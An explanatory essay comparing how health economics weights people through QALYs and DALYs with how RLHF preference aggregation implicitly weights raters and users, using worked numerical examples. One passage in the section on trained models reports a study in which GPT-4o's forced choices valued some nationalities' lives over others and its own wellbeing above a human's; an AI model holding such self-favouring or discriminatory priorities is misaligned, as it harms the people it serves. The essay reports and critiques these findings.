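# Lessons from health metrics for weighting different people's stakes in AI training

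## How preferences train AI models and what QALYs and DALYs measure

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the main way developers turn a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, into an assistant that people find useful. Developers show pairs of answers to people called raters, record which answer they prefer, and train the model to produce more answers of the preferred kind. Developers usually pay or ask raters to judge the answers, which often will never affect the raters but can greatly affect other people. A person's stake is how much better or worse off they would be under one model behaviour than under another. For example, someone about to take two medicines together has a larger stake in a chatbot's reply about combining them than someone who is only curious. People also disagree about what a good answer is, but a developer trains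 the model on a single objective and so has to combine their preferences, a step called preference aggregation.

Health economists, who study how to spend limited health budgets, have worked on a similar problem for about fifty years. A health service that cannot pay for everything has to weigh a hepatitis treatment against a measles vaccine, and so weigh what some patients stand to gain against what others do. The two main units for this are the quality-adjusted life year (QALY) and the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), which both put a number on how much a condition matters. Whether that method could justify giving people unequal weight in AI training depends first on what the numbers used in health economics and in AI training measure.

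### From comparisons to a trained model

RLHF starts from a model that has already learned to predict text. Developers first train it further on good answers that people have written, then switch to comparisons because people find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Their running example comes from PRISM, a collection of people's judgements on answers from several models. When asked who the South African president is, one model gave only Jacob Zuma's name. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change, so the user should check. The rater preferred the second answer.

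From many thousands of such choices, developers fit a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a single number, its score. Nobody observes the score directly. Developers infer it with the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y) - r(y'))}}$$

Here r(y) is the score of answer y to a question, and the left-hand side is the probability that a rater prefers y to another answer y'. If the two scores are equal, the probability is 50%. It rises to about 73% if y scores 1 point higher, 88% if it scores 2 points higher and 95% if it scores 3 points higher. Fitting the reward model means searching for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

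In the last stage, the language model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model towards higher scores. Developers subtract a penalty from the score for drifting too far from the starting model. Without this penalty, training tends to produce answers that score well only because the reward model scores them wrongly. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimization, skips the separate reward model and adjusts the language model directly on the comparisons, but it still uses the Bradley-Terry formula.

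That formula depends only on the differences between scores. Adding 10 to every answer's score would leave every predicted choice the same, so comparisons cannot determine the scores' absolute level. The scale has no zero that means "useless" or 1 that means "ideal".

The basic version also assumes that all raters share one set of scores, which they do not. Suppose that 100 people compare a short answer about a common medicine with a longer one that lists the drugs that are dangerous to take with it, and 73 prefer the short one. The fitted gap between the answers' scores is then about 1 in favour of the short answer (the natural logarithm of 73/27). The gap would be the same whether the other 27 slightly preferred more detail or all took the medicine and could die from a bad combination, because it depends on how often people chose each answer and doesn't measure how much the choice mattered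 to them.

Economists call a rule that ranks outcomes by how everybody fares under them a social welfare function. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) says ordinary reward learning can behave like a hidden social welfare function. Pooling many raters' judgements yields a score whose meaning depends on who the raters were and on the statistical model that combined their answers, so the score is not a neutral "human preference". Direct preference optimization has the same problem, as does the newer practice of having an AI model make the comparisons, sometimes according to a short list of written principles. When an AI model makes the comparisons, the preferences come from whoever wrote the principles, or from whatever trained the judging model, and no longer from any sample of people.

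### Health in units of years

A QALY is a year of life multiplied by a quality weight, which represents the person's state of health during that year. Full health has a weight of 1, being dead has a weight of 0, and states that people judge worse than being dead have negative weights. Researchers obtain the weights by asking people, usually members of the general public, to value descriptions of ill health.

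Suppose a patient would live 10 more years at a quality weight of 0.6 without treatment, and 12 more years at 0.75 with it (the numbers are invented). She would have 10 × 0.6 = 6 QALYs without treatment and 12 × 0.75 = 9 with it, so the treatment gains 3 QALYs. Half of the gain comes from better health during the ten years she would have lived anyway, and half from the two extra years. A real appraisal would usually discount the later years, which makes all these figures somewhat smaller.

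The same arithmetic applies to whole populations. *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)* (Turner, Chua and colleagues, 2026) cites an English study that put life expectancy at birth at 79.7 years for men and 83.3 for women. Quality-adjusted life expectancy was 68.21 years for men and 68.24 for women, so the adjustment reduced the women's advantage from 3.6 years to 0.03.

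The term QALY dates from the early 1970s, when researchers wanted an index of how good health care was. The first proposal to use it in cost-effectiveness analysis, which compares treatments by their cost per unit of health gained, came in 1977. QALYs are now used mainly for this purpose.

Multiplying a health state's weight by its duration matches a person's own preferences only under some fairly demanding conditions, as Turner and colleagues recount. The value of a health state must not depend on how long it lasts. Someone who would give up 2 of 10 remaining years to be rid of a condition must also be willing to give up 4 of 20. And a sure extra year must be exactly as good as an even chance of two extra years or none, but studies of such gambles consistently find that people don't meet this last condition. So a QALY total only approximates one person's preferences about her own life, even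 before anyone adds it to somebody else's. The QALY scale does have two fixed points, full health and being dead, which a reward model's score lacks.

The DALY, by contrast, measures lost health. In 1992 the World Bank commissioned a study of the world's diseases for its 1993 *World Development Report*. Christopher Murray at Harvard and Alan Lopez at the World Health Organization (WHO) led the work. They introduced the DALY as a single unit for the damage from more than 100 diseases and injuries in eight regions, according to *History of global burden of disease assessment at the World Health Organization* (2020) by Mathers, who later ran the WHO's own estimates. Mental disorders ranked among the leading causes of lost health, which surprised officials used to counting deaths. From the start, the DALY's developers also meant it for judging health programmes by how many DALYs each one averts.

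A DALY total is a sum of two parts:

$$\text{DALYs} = \text{years of life lost} + \text{years lived with disability}$$

Years of life lost are the number of deaths multiplied by the remaining life expectancy at the age of death. Years lived with disability are the number of people who have the condition multiplied by its disability weight, which runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a loss equivalent to death. For example, a disease might kill 10 people in a town in one year, each of whom could have expected to live another 30 years, while 500 others live with it all year at a disability weight of 0.2. The deaths would contribute 10 × 30 = 300 years and the illness 500 × 0.2 = 100, for a total burden of 400 DALYs. A vaccine that prevented half the deaths and half the illness would avert 200 DALYs.

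Calculating "years still to expect" involves a moral choice. If researchers used each country's own life expectancy, a death at 30 would count for less in a poor country than in a rich one. The global studies therefore use one table for everyone, based on the longest remaining life expectancy recorded in any country at each age.

Some analysts treat a disability weight as one minus the quality weight for the same condition, and Turner and colleagues advise them to report this as a limitation. In the surveys behind recent disability weights, respondents judge which of two people is healthier, which is a narrower question than which life they would rather have. A permanent condition such as blindness can change a person's life a great deal without making them unhealthy in that sense.

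### One QALY, whoever gains it

Adding QALYs across people requires deciding how much one person's QALY is worth relative to another's. By convention they are worth the same, which health economists sum up in the slogan "a QALY is a QALY is a QALY". A QALY gained from a measles vaccine counts the same as one gained from preventing a road accident, regardless of the age or sex of the person who gains it.

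In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the National Health Service on which treatments are worth their cost, instructs its committees to treat all QALYs as equal in the standard analysis. Its current manual allows exceptions, chiefly for severe illness, but the corresponding table in *The reference case*, from the 2013 edition, listed none.

The rule is a value judgement that no survey or trial could show to be true. It treats units of health equally, which is easy to mistake for treating people equally. Saving a 20-year-old might yield 50 QALYs and saving a 75-year-old 10, so a service that maximises QALYs would always prefer to save the 20-year-old. *The application of the QALY measure in the assessment of the effects*, a review of QALYs for older people, calls the rule more egalitarian than utilitarian. That seems half right. The rule does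 count each unit equally, but choosing the option with the largest total is a clearly utilitarian procedure.

### Weights on stakes, on people and on judgements

A proposal to "give some people more weight" can mean different things, and each is possible in both health economics and AI training.

A stake weight depends on how much a person stands to gain or lose, and the same rule applies to everyone. Ordinary QALY calculations work this way. If one treatment lifts a patient from 0.5 to 0.8 for ten years, it gains 3 QALYs. If another lifts a different patient from 0.90 to 0.95 for ten years, it gains half a QALY. The first patient's claim therefore counts six times as much as the second's, and the ratio would reverse if they swapped conditions. A developer could weight judgements of the answers about the medicine in a similar way. Suppose that each of the 27 people who take it has three times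 as much to lose from a poor answer as each of the other 73, and that the developer weights everyone's judgements in proportion. The longer answer then wins by 81 to 73. The weight of 3 applies to anyone who takes the medicine, for as long as they take it. Engineers can easily add it as a multiplier on each comparison when fitting the reward model, but it is hard to know that the multiplier should be 3.

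A person weight makes equal gains count differently depending on who receives them. Health economists call these equity weights or distributional weights, and *Incorporating equity in economic evaluations* describes a literature on how to set them, developed by people who doubt that every QALY should count the same. For example, the health of relatives who look after a patient can also suffer, and *Modelling Informal Carers’ Health-Related Quality of Life* cites a finding that people value an effect on a carer at 74% of the same effect on a patient, which would give a carer's QALY a weight of 0.74. The early DALY also had person weights, which gave less value to years lived in childhood and old age. In AI training, MaxMin-RLHF comes close to the extreme case of such weighting. Rawat lists it among the attempts to make the aggregation rule explicit. It trains the model to do as well as possible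 for whichever group of people it currently serves worst, so an improvement for a better-served group doesn't count, however large it is.

A reliability weight gives a rater's judgement more influence because it is thought more accurate, whatever the rater's own stake. *Reflections on key methodological decisions in national burden of disease assessments* reports that a panel of ten health experts first set disability weights on a large scale in the 1990s, valuing 483 health states. They were chosen because they were familiar with the conditions. In effect, their judgement had a weight of 1 and everyone else's a weight of 0, though the experts had nothing in particular to gain. After criticism, later rounds drew on the judgements of more than 60,000 members of the public.

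The AI version is a small addition to the Bradley-Terry formula. Researchers multiply the gap in scores by a number β for each rater, which is high for raters whose choices follow the shared scores closely and low for those who choose almost at random:

$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(r(y) - r(y'))}}$$

When two answers' scores differ by 1, a rater with a β of 2 picks the better one 88% of the time, and a rater with a β of 0.2 picks it only 55% of the time. When the scores are equal, one choice by the first rater moves the estimate ten times as much as one choice by the second. A patient who depends on a medicine but is too frightened to read carefully could get a much lower β than a pharmacist who has never taken it.

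Liu and colleagues point out that a single β per rater is crude, since the same person may be reliable on some topics and not on others. A more serious problem for keeping accuracy and stakes separate is that β and the gap in scores enter the formula only as a product. A rater may choose consistently because she judges well or because the difference between the answers is larger for her than for other people, and her choices look the same either way. A developer who means to reward accuracy may therefore be rewarding stakes without knowing it, or the reverse.

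### The state and the person in it

In principle, a quality weight belongs to a health state rather than to any particular person. NICE assigns each state a number and multiplies it by the time patients spend in that state. Researchers on the Global Burden of Disease study, the successor to the World Bank's project, apply their disability weights uniformly across age, sex and place, as *The global epidemiology and health burden of the autism spectrum* notes. Turner and colleagues state explicitly that today's disability weights concern how healthy a state is, not the worth of persons.

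In the 1990s, health professionals set disability weights by comparing extending the lives of healthy people with extending the lives of people who had a disabling condition. *Applying methods of the global burden of diseases, injuries, and risk factors* describes the resulting weights as, in effect, judgements partly about the value of an affected person's life. That criticism helped lead to the current method, in which people are asked who is healthier.

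However, the multiplication stays the same when the question changes. People recover from a broken leg, but a woman born with a lifelong spinal condition has it every year she lives. If its quality weight is 0.6, a drug that gives her ten more years gains 6 QALYs, while the same drug gains 10 for a person who is otherwise in full health. *A principled approach to non-discrimination in cost-effectiveness*, a 2024 paper on alternatives to the QALY, treats it as well understood that QALYs violate a principle of non-discrimination. The official reply is that the 0.6 describes the condition and not the woman. Much of the later dispute over QALYs is about whether that reply can hold for a lifelong condition.

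## How some people come to count more than others in AI training

NICE counts every QALY equally in its standard analysis and publishes that rule, so critics can challenge it. AI developers who pool raters' comparisons seldom publish a rule for how much each person's preferences count, but their training still gives each person a weight.

Suppose a chatbot has 100 users, and its developer must choose between laying out answers in visual tables and writing them as plain text. Tables help 95 of the users slightly, by 0.01 each on a common scale of benefit. The other five are blind and use screen readers, which read pages aloud but garble these tables, so they lose 0.30 each (all the figures are invented). In a vote, tables win 95 to 5. If the developer adds up gains and losses instead, tables bring 95 × 0.01 = 0.95 of benefit and do 5 × 0.30 = 1.50 of harm, so plain text wins.

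### Where the weights enter

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, describe the developer's task as finding the model that makes a weighted sum as large as possible:

$$U = \sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n u_n$$

Here $u_n$ is how much person n benefits from the model's behaviour, $w_n$ is that person's weight, and the weights add up to 1. The justification for using a sum comes from a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. If society's preferences between risky prospects obey the standard axioms of rational choice, and society is indifferent whenever every member is, then its preferences must take the form of a weighted sum of its members' preferences. The theorem doesn't determine what the weights should be.

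With equal weights, this sum already favours plain text in the example, because each $u_n$ includes the size of the person's stake. The trouble is that a developer who has only comparisons doesn't know the sizes. Anyone who wants stakes to count has to add them from outside, as multipliers on the comparisons:

$$L(r) = \sum_{i} w_{n(i)} \log\left(1 + e^{-(r(y_i^+) - r(y_i^-))}\right)$$

In comparison i, person n(i) chose answer $y_i^+$ over answer $y_i^-$, and r is the score the reward model gives each answer. Training adjusts these scores to minimize the loss, L. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard version of this loss, which has no weights and so in effect sets every w to 1.

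If each of the 100 users makes one comparison, the standard version puts tables ahead by the natural logarithm of 95/5, or about 2.9 points. If the developer multiplies the five screen-reader users' comparisons by w, the lead becomes the logarithm of 95/(5w). This falls to zero when w is 19, so plain text wins only if w is above 19. These users' stakes are 30 times as large as the other users', so weighting by stakes would make plain text win. If their stakes were only 15 times as large, tables would win, and would also be the better choice by the weighted sum.

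### Weights that nobody chose

A person's influence on the scores depends on her weight, w, and on how many comparisons she supplies. Setting every w to 1 therefore gives people equal influence only if they all supply the same number of comparisons. Anyone the developer never recruited still has no influence.

Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, contrasted RLHF with an election, which has a fixed set of voters who are all assumed to know every candidate. In RLHF, the raters may not represent the population, each sees only a small part of the material, and there is no guarantee about which raters judge which parts. If five of a chatbot's 100 users use a screen reader and the developer picks 20 users at random as raters, there is a 32% chance that none of the five is picked. The chance that no rater uses a screen reader rises to 100% if the labelling website doesn't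 work with one.

Developers also decide what qualifications raters need and whether to drop those who give too many unexpected answers. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), developers make these choices in very different ways and often justify them only partly or not at all in their technical reports. In the example, if developers dropped raters who often disagree with the rest as ordinary quality control, they would remove the screen-reader users first, since those users disagree with 95% of their colleagues whenever the layout matters.

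The number of comparisons each person completes matters just as much. Suppose that each of the 95 completes 100 comparisons, while the five screen-reader users work more slowly and complete 20 each. The five then supply 100 of the 9,600 comparisons, so their share of the influence drops from 5% to about 1%, and each would need a weight above 95 to outweigh the others. Researchers can correct for this by averaging within each person first and then across people. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports one set of averages calculated both ways, to check whether prolific raters dominated. The two versions differed by less than one point in every category, so the correction made little difference there, but it matters when the people who label most also have different preferences from the rest.

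Even a well-balanced pool of raters may be answering the wrong question. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that developers mistake judgements about a particular norm for people's preferences all things considered. A sighted rater asked to pick the clearer answer will rightly choose the table. Developers then train on her choice as though it showed which answer is better overall and for everyone.

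Pooling the comparisons can discount a minority further. Halpern and colleagues show that, with unlimited data and a completely flexible reward model, standard training ranks answers by the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative. A compromise can lose under this rule, despite the rule's reputation for favouring compromises. Suppose 95 of 100 people prefer tables and five prefer plain text. The developer then adds a third format, a table followed by a plain-text summary, and everyone ranks it second. With two points for a first place and one for a second, tables get 190 points, the mixed format 100 and plain text 10.

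Many developers collect several judgements of the same pair of answers and keep only the majority's choice, as Halpern and colleagues also note. This discards the screen-reader users' comparisons before training starts, which amounts to giving them a weight of 0.

If the developer keeps them, pooled training produces a model that affects people, on average, exactly as if it answered each question by picking a rater at random and doing what that rater chose. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove this under their assumptions. Recruitment therefore sets the weights. In the example, the model would write plain text 5% of the time.

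The last stage of RLHF can reduce even that 5%, because it pushes the language model towards high scores. Halpern and colleagues give an idealised formula in which halving the penalty for drifting from the starting model squares the factor by which training multiplies the odds of one answer over another. If the starting model uses both formats equally often and a given penalty leads to odds of 19 to 1 for tables, halving that penalty would raise the odds to 361 to 1, and plain text would appear 0.3% of the time.

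How much harm this does depends on how often a small group cares a great deal about something while a large majority has a slight preference the other way. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that in such cases picking a rater at random can achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible total benefit. In real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers, they found that this pattern did not generally arise and that the losses were limited. That is somewhat reassuring, but they inferred how strongly people felt from how consistently they chose, which is a poor guide to what someone stands to lose. Pooled training also left some of the 2,387 people who had judged chatbot answers worse off than if the model had chosen between answers at random.

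One argument for ignoring the size of stakes is that a plain vote gives nobody a reason to exaggerate them. If the developer instead added up the stakes users reported, the 95 could each claim a gain of 0.02, and tables would win by 1.90 to 1.50.

### A simulated jury and a food charity

Some researchers have set the weights openly. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) was an early attempt, and dealt with toxicity classifiers, programs that flag abusive comments online. Developers usually train them on the majority vote of several paid labellers. Gordon and colleagues objected that this determines, without anyone saying so, whose view of abuse the program learns. They cited earlier work in which properly counting minority labels cut a classifier's measured performance from 0.95 to 0.73, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.

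Their system learns to predict how each labeller would judge a new comment. The developer then specifies a jury, for example six men and six women, divided equally among four ethnic groups. The system draws labellers who fit the seats, predicts their verdicts, repeats this many times and reports a typical result. The developer can also vary the seats by comment, so that religious people sit on the jury when a comment is about religion.

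Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries. Compared with the juries implicit in a large toxicity dataset, the moderators' juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members and 31.5 times as many non-binary members. The new juries changed 14% of the program's decisions. The program also predicted individual jurors' ratings with an average error of 0.62, against 1.05 for a standard model that ignores who is judging. The jurors' votes were still predictions, though, so giving a group more seats also gives more weight to any errors in predicting its members' votes.

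Gordon and colleagues' main reason for seating more women and Black jurors is about stakes: harassers often target these groups. But the seats go to everyone in the group, including members who have never been harassed, so the method uses a person weight as a proxy for a stake weight. It also doesn't determine how many seats a group should have. If the chatbot's developer gave screen-reader users seven of the twelve seats, plain text would win a majority vote, and each of the five screen-reader users would count about 27 times as much as each of the other 95 people. With five seats they would lose, and the developer would need a reason from outside the method to prefer seven.

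In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) had already tried letting the people involved set the weights. They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers drive surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations such as food pantries and shelters. Staff chose each donation's recipient by hand, often for convenience, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations. The charity wanted a program that would share the food more fairly without making volunteers drive too far.

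Over a year, 23 participants, who were staff, donors, volunteers and employees of recipient organisations, helped to build the program. Each compared 40 to 50 pairs of possible recipients that differed in factors such as distance, local poverty and recent donations. The researchers used these choices to train a small model of each participant's views. Participants could also write their own scoring rule. Of the 15 who completed every stage, ten preferred the trained model and five preferred their own rule. For each new donation, every participant's model ranked the possible recipients, and the program combined the rankings using the Borda count.

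The researchers then asked whether everyone's ranking should count equally, and all but one participant said no. On average, they gave 46% of the votes to the charity's staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. Thirteen of 15 gave staff the most votes, because staff ran the operation and knew the whole system. Fourteen gave donors the fewest votes, or tied them for the fewest, and the donors themselves agreed.

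Lee and colleagues applied these shares by giving each group its percentage as votes out of 100 and dividing them equally among its members, so each person's votes depended on how many people from their group took part. The three staff members had 46/3, or about 15.3 votes each. If only those who finished every stage are counted, five people from recipient organisations shared 24 votes, or 4.8 each, while two donors shared 11, or 5.5 each. A donor would then have had more votes than someone from a recipient organisation, although the participants had agreed that donors should matter least.

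The participants' reasons mostly concerned role and knowledge, so their percentages are closer to reliability weights than to stake weights. The people who would eat the food had no vote, and employees of recipient organisations were supposed to represent their interests. Lee and colleagues explain that these clients generally knew nothing about how the donations reached them and that the charity had no contact details for them. Those are practical reasons for the exclusion, but people who may go hungry probably had more at stake than a shop manager with leftover bread.

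Few later projects have given participants as much control. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) reviewed 80 papers that described their approach as participatory and found that most projects consulted people about particular details but left the key design decisions to the developers. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) discusses systems assembled from many contributors' models. It mentions WeBuildAI's voting as one way to govern them but doesn't try it. It also raises the possibility of giving contributors more say the more their models add, regardless of what they stand to lose. Wojtowicz and colleagues reuse the Pittsburgh data in their tests and leave open who should choose the weights.

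As of December 2026, no published scheme appears to derive weights for users or raters from QALYs or DALYs.

### What trained models seem to value

QALYs do appear in research on AI models for another purpose, to measure whom a finished model favours. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, made language models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving different numbers of people from different countries. They asked each question several times and in both orders, and used the answers to estimate a utility for every outcome. For each country they then fitted a curve:

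$$U(N) = a \ln N + b$$

N is the number of people saved, and a and b are constants for that country. Two groups are worth the same to the model when their curves reach the same height, which gives an exchange rate between lives. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, roughly ten American lives were worth one Japanese life. In another test, the researchers described people's wellbeing in QALYs, and GPT-4o's choices put its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. If these were real person weights, they would break the rule that a QALY is a QALY whoever gains it.

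The method makes small differences look large. If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate between them is e^((b₁ − b₂)/a). A difference of 0.7a between their b values makes one life in the first country worth two in the second, and a difference of 2.3a makes it worth ten, even if nobody asked the model to choose between one person and ten.

Critics found that the results also depended heavily on how the question was asked. When one critic reworded it, GPT-4o and its smaller version showed much weaker preferences between nationalities and religions. When others allowed a neutral answer, GPT-4o consistently valued lives equally. Mazeika reported that letting models reason before answering brought the exchange rates much closer to one for one. Arctotherium's blog post *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated* applied a similar method to newer models, so most of the same doubts apply to it.

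The ten-to-one figure is therefore weak evidence of how GPT-4o would have treated its users. Forced choices are still relevant, though, because a model that ranks patients or job applicants has to put somebody first.

*Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026), a study of AI advice to companies, provides better evidence that training changes such rankings, because it compares the same model before and after further training. Park used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, in its original form and in the version that Meta had trained further to follow instructions and behave acceptably. Both versions ranked five groups by priority in eight business decisions, such as how to cut costs. Each group made a reasonable request, such as higher margins for shareholders or no layoffs for employees. Park collected 50 rankings per decision from each version.

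The original version ranked shareholders first 69% of the time and customers first 8% of the time. After further training, those figures were 28% and 42%. Park also measured how far the average priorities were from equal treatment of the five groups, on a scale from 0 (equal treatment) to 0.4 (a model that always gives the same ranking). The distance fell only from 0.316 to 0.300, so the extra training changed which groups came first but left the priorities almost as unequal.

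The comparison can't separate the effect of raters' preferences from the effect of Meta's other training at the same stage, and one small model may not be typical. But a company that uses a commercial model has even less evidence than Park did. It can adjust its instructions to the model, but it usually has no earlier version to compare and no way to see or change the priorities that came from the developer's training.

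## How health researchers put a number on a condition, and whom they ask

In the chatbot example, plain text is the better choice because each of the five screen-reader users loses 0.30 with tables. A developer who wanted to weight people by their stakes would have to measure that loss. Tables bring the other 95 users a total benefit of 0.95, so plain text is better only if each of the five loses more than 0.95/5 = 0.19. The developer would wrongly choose tables if they underestimated the loss by more than about 37%, for example by using an instrument that measured it as 0.15.

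Health researchers have measured losses of this kind for decades, and their results give some idea of whether that accuracy is realistic.

### Five ways to ask

The simplest tool is the visual analogue scale, a line that usually runs from 0 for the worst health imaginable to 100 for the best. Respondents mark where a described state, such as frequent headaches, belongs on it. If they also mark being dead, researchers can turn the marks into a quality weight:

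$$\text{quality weight} = \frac{\text{mark for the state} - \text{mark for being dead}}{100 - \text{mark for being dead}}$$

Someone who puts frequent headaches at 76 and being dead at 20 on the 0-to-100 line gives headaches a weight of 56/80 = 0.7. But people avoid the ends of the line, and where they put one state depends on which others they see next to it. "The worst health imaginable" also means different things to different people. Wiedermann and Frick (2014) conclude in *Using Surveys to Calculate Disability-Adjusted Life-Years* that the marks show only the order of the states, whereas calculating a QALY also requires the distances between them.

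In a standard gamble, an interviewer offers respondents a choice between staying in a health state for certain and a treatment that brings full health with probability p and death otherwise. The interviewer varies p until the respondent finds the two options equally good. Full health counts as 1 and being dead as 0, so the gamble is worth p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p, and the health state must be worth the same. For example, someone who finds living with headaches as good as a treatment that works 80% of the time gives headaches a weight of 0.8.

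The trouble is that a person who is frightened of gambling with her life will demand a high p even if the headaches bother her a great deal. Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019), in *QALYs without bias?*, give a formula that corrects for this. If people take probabilities at face value but feel a loss λ times as strongly as an equal gain, it becomes:

$$\text{quality weight} = \frac{p}{p + \lambda(1 - p)}$$

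With a λ of 2, an answer of 80% means a weight of 0.8/(0.8 + 0.4) = 0.67. The standard formula would have made her headaches look milder than she finds them.

In a time trade-off, respondents give up years instead of taking risks. The interviewer looks for the number of years in full health that would be as good as, say, ten years with headaches:

$$\text{quality weight} = \frac{\text{years in full health}}{\text{years in the state}}$$

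Someone who settles on seven years gives headaches a weight of 7/10 = 0.7. People who care less about the distant future give up their last years more readily, which makes the headaches look worse than they are. Others refuse to give up any time for a mild condition, so it gets a weight of 1, as though it did no harm. *Individual differences in the use of the response scale* describes both patterns. *Influenced from the start* (Augestad, Stavem and colleagues, 2016) points out that the interviewer's opening offer is arbitrary and may shift the answer towards it.

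Standard gambles usually produce higher weights than time trade-offs for the same state. Lipman and colleagues tested whether known biases explain the gap. They asked 99 students in Rotterdam to value three health states with both methods, imagining that they had fallen ill at 50 with 20 years left to live. The students also made other choices, which the researchers used to estimate how strongly each student felt losses, how they treated probabilities and how much they valued later years. The gap disappeared when the researchers corrected for all three. This is encouraging, but the students judged fairly mild states, and agreement between the two methods doesn't show that either is right.

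A person trade-off sets one group of people against another, which makes it the closest of these methods to the developer's problem. Respondents might choose between a programme that gives 100 healthy people an extra year of life and one that frees a larger number of people from headaches for a year. If they can't choose when the second programme helps 500 people, then the disability weight for headaches is:

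$$\text{disability weight} = \frac{\text{healthy people given an extra year}}{\text{people cured for a year}} = \frac{100}{500} = 0.2$$

Wiedermann and Frick note that many people refuse to answer because they don't want to discriminate against either group. Those who do answer may be expressing a view about fairness as well as about headaches.

The paired comparisons behind today's disability weights, in which respondents pick the healthier of two people from short descriptions, are much easier to answer. The analysis closely resembles the fitting of a reward model, with a normal curve, Φ, in place of the Bradley-Terry curve:

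$$P(\text{A is healthier than B}) = \Phi(s_A - s_B)$$

If 84% of people pick A, the two states are 1 unit apart, and if 98% do, they are about 2 units apart. As in RLHF, the gap depends on how many people agree and not on how large the difference is. If everyone can see that one person's hearing is slightly worse than another's, the formula puts the two states far apart.

As in a reward model, the comparisons also don't fix where 0 and 1 lie on the scale. To set those points, researchers add population health equivalence questions, which compare two health programmes. One prevents 1,000 people from getting an illness that kills quickly, and the other prevents between 1,500 and 10,000 people from getting a lifelong condition that isn't fatal. Respondents say which programme does more for the population's health. If they split evenly when the second programme helps 5,000 people, the condition's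 disability weight is about 1,000/5,000 = 0.2.

This last step has worked poorly outside the original study. Haagsma, Maertens de Noordhout and colleagues (2015), in *Assessing disability weights based on the responses of 30,660 people*, surveyed Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden. Raising the number of people helped from 1,500 to 10,000 should have changed many respondents' answers, but the share who chose the second programme rose by only 12 percentage points among the least educated and 19 among the most educated. In Japan, Nomura, Yamamoto and colleagues (2021), in *How do Japanese rate the severity of different diseases and injuries?*, found that about half of respondents chose the second programme however severe the condition was. In Cape Town, Neethling, Jelsma and colleagues (2016), in *Disability weights from a household survey in a low socio-economic setting*, tried to set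 the scale with time trade-offs instead, but these ranked the conditions in roughly the opposite order to the comparisons. All three teams resorted to data from the 2010 global study.

The comparisons were more reliable. When the European survey repeated a pair, about three-quarters of respondents gave the same answer, compared with the half expected by chance. In Japan, 21.6% changed their answer. A developer who uses comparisons can therefore expect a usable ranking, but not a measure of how large anyone's stake is.

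### What a new value set changed in Britain

Most QALY calculations in Britain start from the EQ-5D, a questionnaire about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. A table called a value set converts a patient's five answers into a quality weight. The older version of the questionnaire allows three answers to each question, giving 243 possible health states, and the newer one allows five, giving 3,125. Nobody could value them all, so people value a selection and researchers estimate the rest with a statistical model.

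In the older British value set, from a 1993 survey, moderate pain lowers the weight by 0.123, moderate anxiety or depression by 0.071, and any problem at all by a further 0.081. Someone with moderate pain and moderate anxiety but no other problems has a weight of 1 − 0.275 = 0.725. Extreme problems in any of the five areas lower the weight by 0.269 on top of the deductions for the problems themselves.

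*A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L* (2026) provides the replacement. Between January and September 2023, interviewers spoke to 1,200 adults from all four nations of the UK, mostly by video call. Each person valued ten health states by time trade-off. Together they covered 102 states, with about 118 valuations for each, and a model uses these to estimate values for the other 3,000 or so. The researchers excluded answers that participants marked as ones they would reconsider.

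The worst possible state has a weight of −0.567, so a year in it cancels out a little over half a year in full health. An ordinary time trade-off can't produce a negative number, because nobody can accept fewer than zero healthy years. For states that seem worse than being dead, interviewers add ten years of full health before the ten years in the state. Someone who thinks this 20-year life is as good as four healthy years gives the state a weight of (4 − 10)/10 = −0.6. The lowest possible answer is zero years, which gives a weight of −1, however terrible the respondent thinks the state is.

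The 1993 interviewers used a different question, which allowed weights as low as −39, and the analysts then rescaled everything below 0 to fit above −1. The worst state was weighted at −0.594. The two surveys gave that state similar weights, but in both of them the researchers had set the lowest possible weight in advance. An English value set proposed in 2018 weighted the worst state at only −0.285. After a review raised concerns about that value set, NICE told companies to keep using the 1993 values.

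The weight of the worst state is almost the same in the new value set as in the old one, but the average weight over all possible states rose from 0.137 to 0.322. Anxiety, depression and trouble with everyday activities also count for relatively more in the new set.

Biz, Alava and Wailoo (2026), in *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England*, reran the models behind 39 past NICE decisions on drugs and other treatments, replacing the old weights with new ones and changing nothing else. For the 17 cancer treatments, which mostly extend life, the QALY gain rose by 12.5% on average. For 11 treatments outside cancer that improve quality of life without extending it, the gain fell by 37.5%. The remaining 11 both extend life and improve its quality, and the gain rose for seven of them and fell for four.

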